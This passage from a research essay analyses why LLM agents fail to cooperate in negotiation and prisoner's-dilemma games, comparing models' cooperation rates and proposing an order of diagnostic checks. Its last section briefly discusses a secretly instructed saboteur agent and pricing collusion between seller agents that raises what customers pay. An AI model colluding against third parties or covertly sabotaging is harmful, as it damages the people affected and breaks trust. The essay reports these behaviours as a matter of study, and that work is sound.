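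### Failures among agents with compatible goals

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, designed a negotiation game that let them vary how much the agents' goals conflicted. Each agent has $18 and three private projects that turn resources into points. The shared supply is 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. The agents can send up to five messages each, then choose their purchases simultaneously. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any resource, both get zero. They play four rounds, with fresh money and supplies each time. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own reward.

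The researchers measured conflict with a compatibility ratio, which is the highest total the two agents could earn together divided by the sum of what each could earn with the whole supply to itself. At 1.0, both agents can get their best result in the same round.

In one scenario with a ratio of 1.0, each agent can earn at most 20 points. The first can do this by buying all 10 stones, for example, and the second by buying either 10 wood or 6 stone and 2 gold. If the first buys the stones and the second buys the wood, both earn 20. If the second buys the stone and gold instead, they ask for 16 stones when only 10 are available, and both get nothing. That would be a coordination failure, because neither agent has anything to gain from the clash.

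In a scenario with a ratio of about 0.5, both agents mainly need stone, and each could earn 27 points with 9 stones. The highest joint total is 29, with 27 points for one agent and 2 for the other. A split of 18 and 9 achieves 93% of that total, but Yao and colleagues count it as a failure to reach the joint optimum. Moving from 18–9 to 27–2 would help one agent and hurt the other, so in a single round this is a preference conflict, not a coordination failure.

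Taking turns at the 27–2 split would give each agent an average of 14.5 points per round, slightly more than taking turns at 18–9. But pairs rarely took turns. When the projects stayed the same from one round to the next, the higher earner changed only 16.3% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, some between copies of the same model and some between different models. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model had already solved alone, with full information and in one attempt. This "oracle" check shows that the models could find the best joint plan, but not that they would find it every time, or while also working out a partner's projects from its messages.

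The researchers then compared pairs of copies that could talk with pairs that couldn't. Efficiency here means the pair's reward as a share of the highest possible joint reward:

| Compatibility ratio | Efficiency without messages | Efficiency with messages | Rounds over the supply limit without messages | Rounds over the limit with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
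| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Messages helped even when the agents' goals conflicted, because both agents wanted to avoid ending up with nothing. When their goals were fully compatible, pairs that exchanged no messages still exceeded the supply in 38.5% of rounds, so conflicting goals can't explain those failures.

In a further test, the researchers showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects before they talked. Across all three levels of compatibility, their efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and the share of rounds over the supply limit fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. But they reached the joint optimum less often, in 50.0% of rounds instead of 52.9%.

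In transparent games with a ratio of 1.0, the agents had compatible goals and no hidden projects, but they still missed the joint optimum in 35.6% of rounds. Most of these failures were small, since the agents exceeded the supply in only 5% of rounds and earned about 90% of the possible reward. Neither a conflict over rewards nor ignorance of the partner's projects can explain this loss.

Part of the problem seems to be that agents settled on a plan too early. When the projects were visible, pairs repeated their previous purchases in 46.7% of the rounds that stayed within the supply limit but missed the joint optimum, up from 23.1%. But these figures cover all levels of compatibility. In a scenario like the one with 27 and 2 points, repeating an 18–9 split might just mean that the agents had reached a bargain.

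Agents also broke agreements about as often when they could see each other's projects (13.8% of rounds) as when they could not (14.8%), according to labels assigned by another language model. In the transcripts, Yao and colleagues found that some agents proposed a split and then worked out their purchases from scratch, without mentioning it. Forgetting a plan in this way is a failure to carry out coordination. Other agents abandoned an accepted plan when they noticed a more profitable purchase, which suggests an incentive problem. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to separate breakdowns in communication from rational defection.

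Similar agents don't necessarily coordinate more easily. At a ratio of 0.5, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini exceeded the supply in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for two copies of Claude and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Copies may be more likely to reach for the same resource. But mixing models didn't help in the Diner's Dilemma groups where one model may have taken announcements more seriously than the others.

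None of these games gave both agents the same goal, such as maximising their joint total. In the 27–2 scenario, telling both agents to do this would remove the conflict, and they would only have to decide which of them should get most of the stone. If pairs still missed the best total, we could no longer attribute the failure to the losing agent protecting its own reward.

### How much of the gap between providers is preference?

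Affonso ran the same 25 models through several social dilemmas, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. The prompts described the rules and the history of play, and the example prompt printed in the paper assigns no goal. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These averages also depend on the models' partners, planning and expectations, so the gap alone isn't enough to conclude that Claude cares about its partners and GPT-5 Nano doesn't.

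The two models faced different sets of partners. GPT-5 Nano played against 15 other models, copies of itself and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination of game and opponent. The difference matters because Claude cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 75% of rounds with a partner that cooperated in 80% of them, and in about 22% with a partner that cooperated in 20%.

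GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so different partners can't explain its low average. But the range is smaller among models that had the same kind of partner. Of those that played only against fixed strategies, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%.

Cooperation in early rounds is also compatible with selfishness. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects earns 14 points in ten rounds, while one that cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 32. The final round is more informative, because the prompt gave the number of rounds and the partner couldn't respond to the last move:

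| Model | Average cooperation | Final-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Below 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |

GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro have very different averages but behaved almost identically in the final round. Both may be selfish, with Gemini better at planning ahead or more confident that its partner would return cooperation. Gemini and Claude have much closer averages but differed by 57 percentage points in the final round. That gap is better evidence of a difference in preferences than the overall range of 1.5% to 71.5%.

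This still isn't proof because, as Affonso acknowledges, Claude may not apply the reasoning that makes defection profitable in the last round. Claude might also have been returning its partner's earlier cooperation, and its final-round average includes both partners that had cooperated and partners that hadn't. A comparison using only a partner that always cooperates would be easier to interpret, as would a one-round game in which the agent has already seen its partner cooperate.

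The provider's name doesn't identify a stable preference either. Affonso finds that it predicts cooperation better than model size or reasoning ability does, but cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Affonso planned to vary the story and the stated goal but didn't do so at scale, so we don't know how much of the spread would remain under the changes of wording discussed earlier.

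Even if Claude cares more about its partner than GPT-5 Nano does, their failure to cooperate wouldn't necessarily be a preference conflict. Both could prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, with only GPT-5 Nano tempted to defect while the other cooperates.

### An order for the checks

To find out why agents defect, a researcher should begin with the simplest explanations and leave binding contracts until the end, because a contract can solve more than one kind of problem. For two agents in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the checks would be:

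| Step | If the agents then cooperate | If they still defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain the payoffs until they answer questions about them correctly | They had probably misunderstood the game | Simple confusion about the payoffs is unlikely |
| 2. Change the labels, option order and story | A habit or norm tied to the wording was involved | The original wording alone isn't the cause |
| 3. Show each agent, in turn, that its partner has cooperated | Doubt about the partner was probably the obstacle | Pessimism about the partner isn't the only cause |
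| 4. Disclose both agents' goals, then tell both to maximise the joint total | Hidden goals, incentives or conflicting goals were involved | Faulty reasoning or failure to follow the new goal is likely |
| 5. Restore the original goals and offer a binding contract | At least one outcome suited both better | They may have a preference conflict, dislike the terms or not understand the contract |

The researcher should reverse each change, except the explanation of the payoffs, before making the next. Otherwise, cooperation at step 5 might come from the new story or the joint goal.

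Step 3 distinguishes a coordination failure from an incentive problem, because agents with α = β = 0.6 should now cooperate, while selfish agents should still defect. As before, drawing the partner's move at random would rule out gratitude as an explanation for cooperation. If only one agent cooperates, the other needs an incentive.

The two parts of step 4 need separate tests. Disclosing the agents' aims alone, as in Yao and colleagues' transparent games, shows whether they had misunderstood each other. A joint goal removes both the conflict between their aims and the reward for exploiting a partner, so if it restores cooperation, we still don't know which of those was the obstacle.

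A contract can then help distinguish selfish agents from agents that want to be ahead, since both would still defect after seeing their partner cooperate. A selfish agent would gain 2 points from a contract that turned mutual defection into mutual cooperation, so it should be willing to give up 1 point to put the contract into effect. An agent that cares only about its lead should refuse, because it would end up 1 point behind. If an agent refuses, the researcher should check that it understands the contract before concluding that the agents' preferences conflict.

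Some causes remain hard to separate even after all five steps. An agent may defect because it doubts its partner or because it particularly dislikes being exploited. With β at 0.6, an agent with an α of 0.6 must be more than 80% confident that its partner will cooperate, while one with an α of 2 must be about 92% confident. Both would cooperate if they knew their partner had, so step 3 can't tell them apart. Varying the stated chance of cooperation, as in the previous section, would help to separate the two causes.

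In repeated games, whether a selfish agent gains by defecting depends on how others respond in later rounds, so the two questions at the start of this section have to be about whole strategies instead of single moves. An agent that defects may expect no punishment, or it may fail to consider later rounds. If it would cooperate only with a partner that punishes defection, its low trust and the incentive to defect are parts of the same problem. Telling the agent its partner's full strategy removes the uncertainty but also changes the problem it faces.

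### Agents with opposed instructions

When users give agents opposed goals, the conflict is real by design. A buyer and a seller may both gain from a deal, but each dollar added to the price helps the seller and hurts the buyer. An agent that concedes just to keep the negotiation friendly represents its user badly.

If an item costs the seller $60 and is worth $50 to the buyer, no price suits both sides, and the agents should walk away. An agent secretly instructed to block a deal, like the saboteur in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, also has no reason to agree, and more trust, clearer messages and better reasoning wouldn't give it one. Counting every missing deal as a failure to cooperate would penalise agents for following their instructions.

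Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, and one of their dilemmas, which they describe as a game between two sellers, illustrates the risk. Each seller earns more by slightly undercutting the other, and "cooperating" means that both keep their prices high. Contracts raised the sellers' average payoff from 2.2 to 4.1, where 5 is the payoff when both charge the highest price. The sellers' preferences were compatible enough for an agreement, but that agreement would make their customers pay more.
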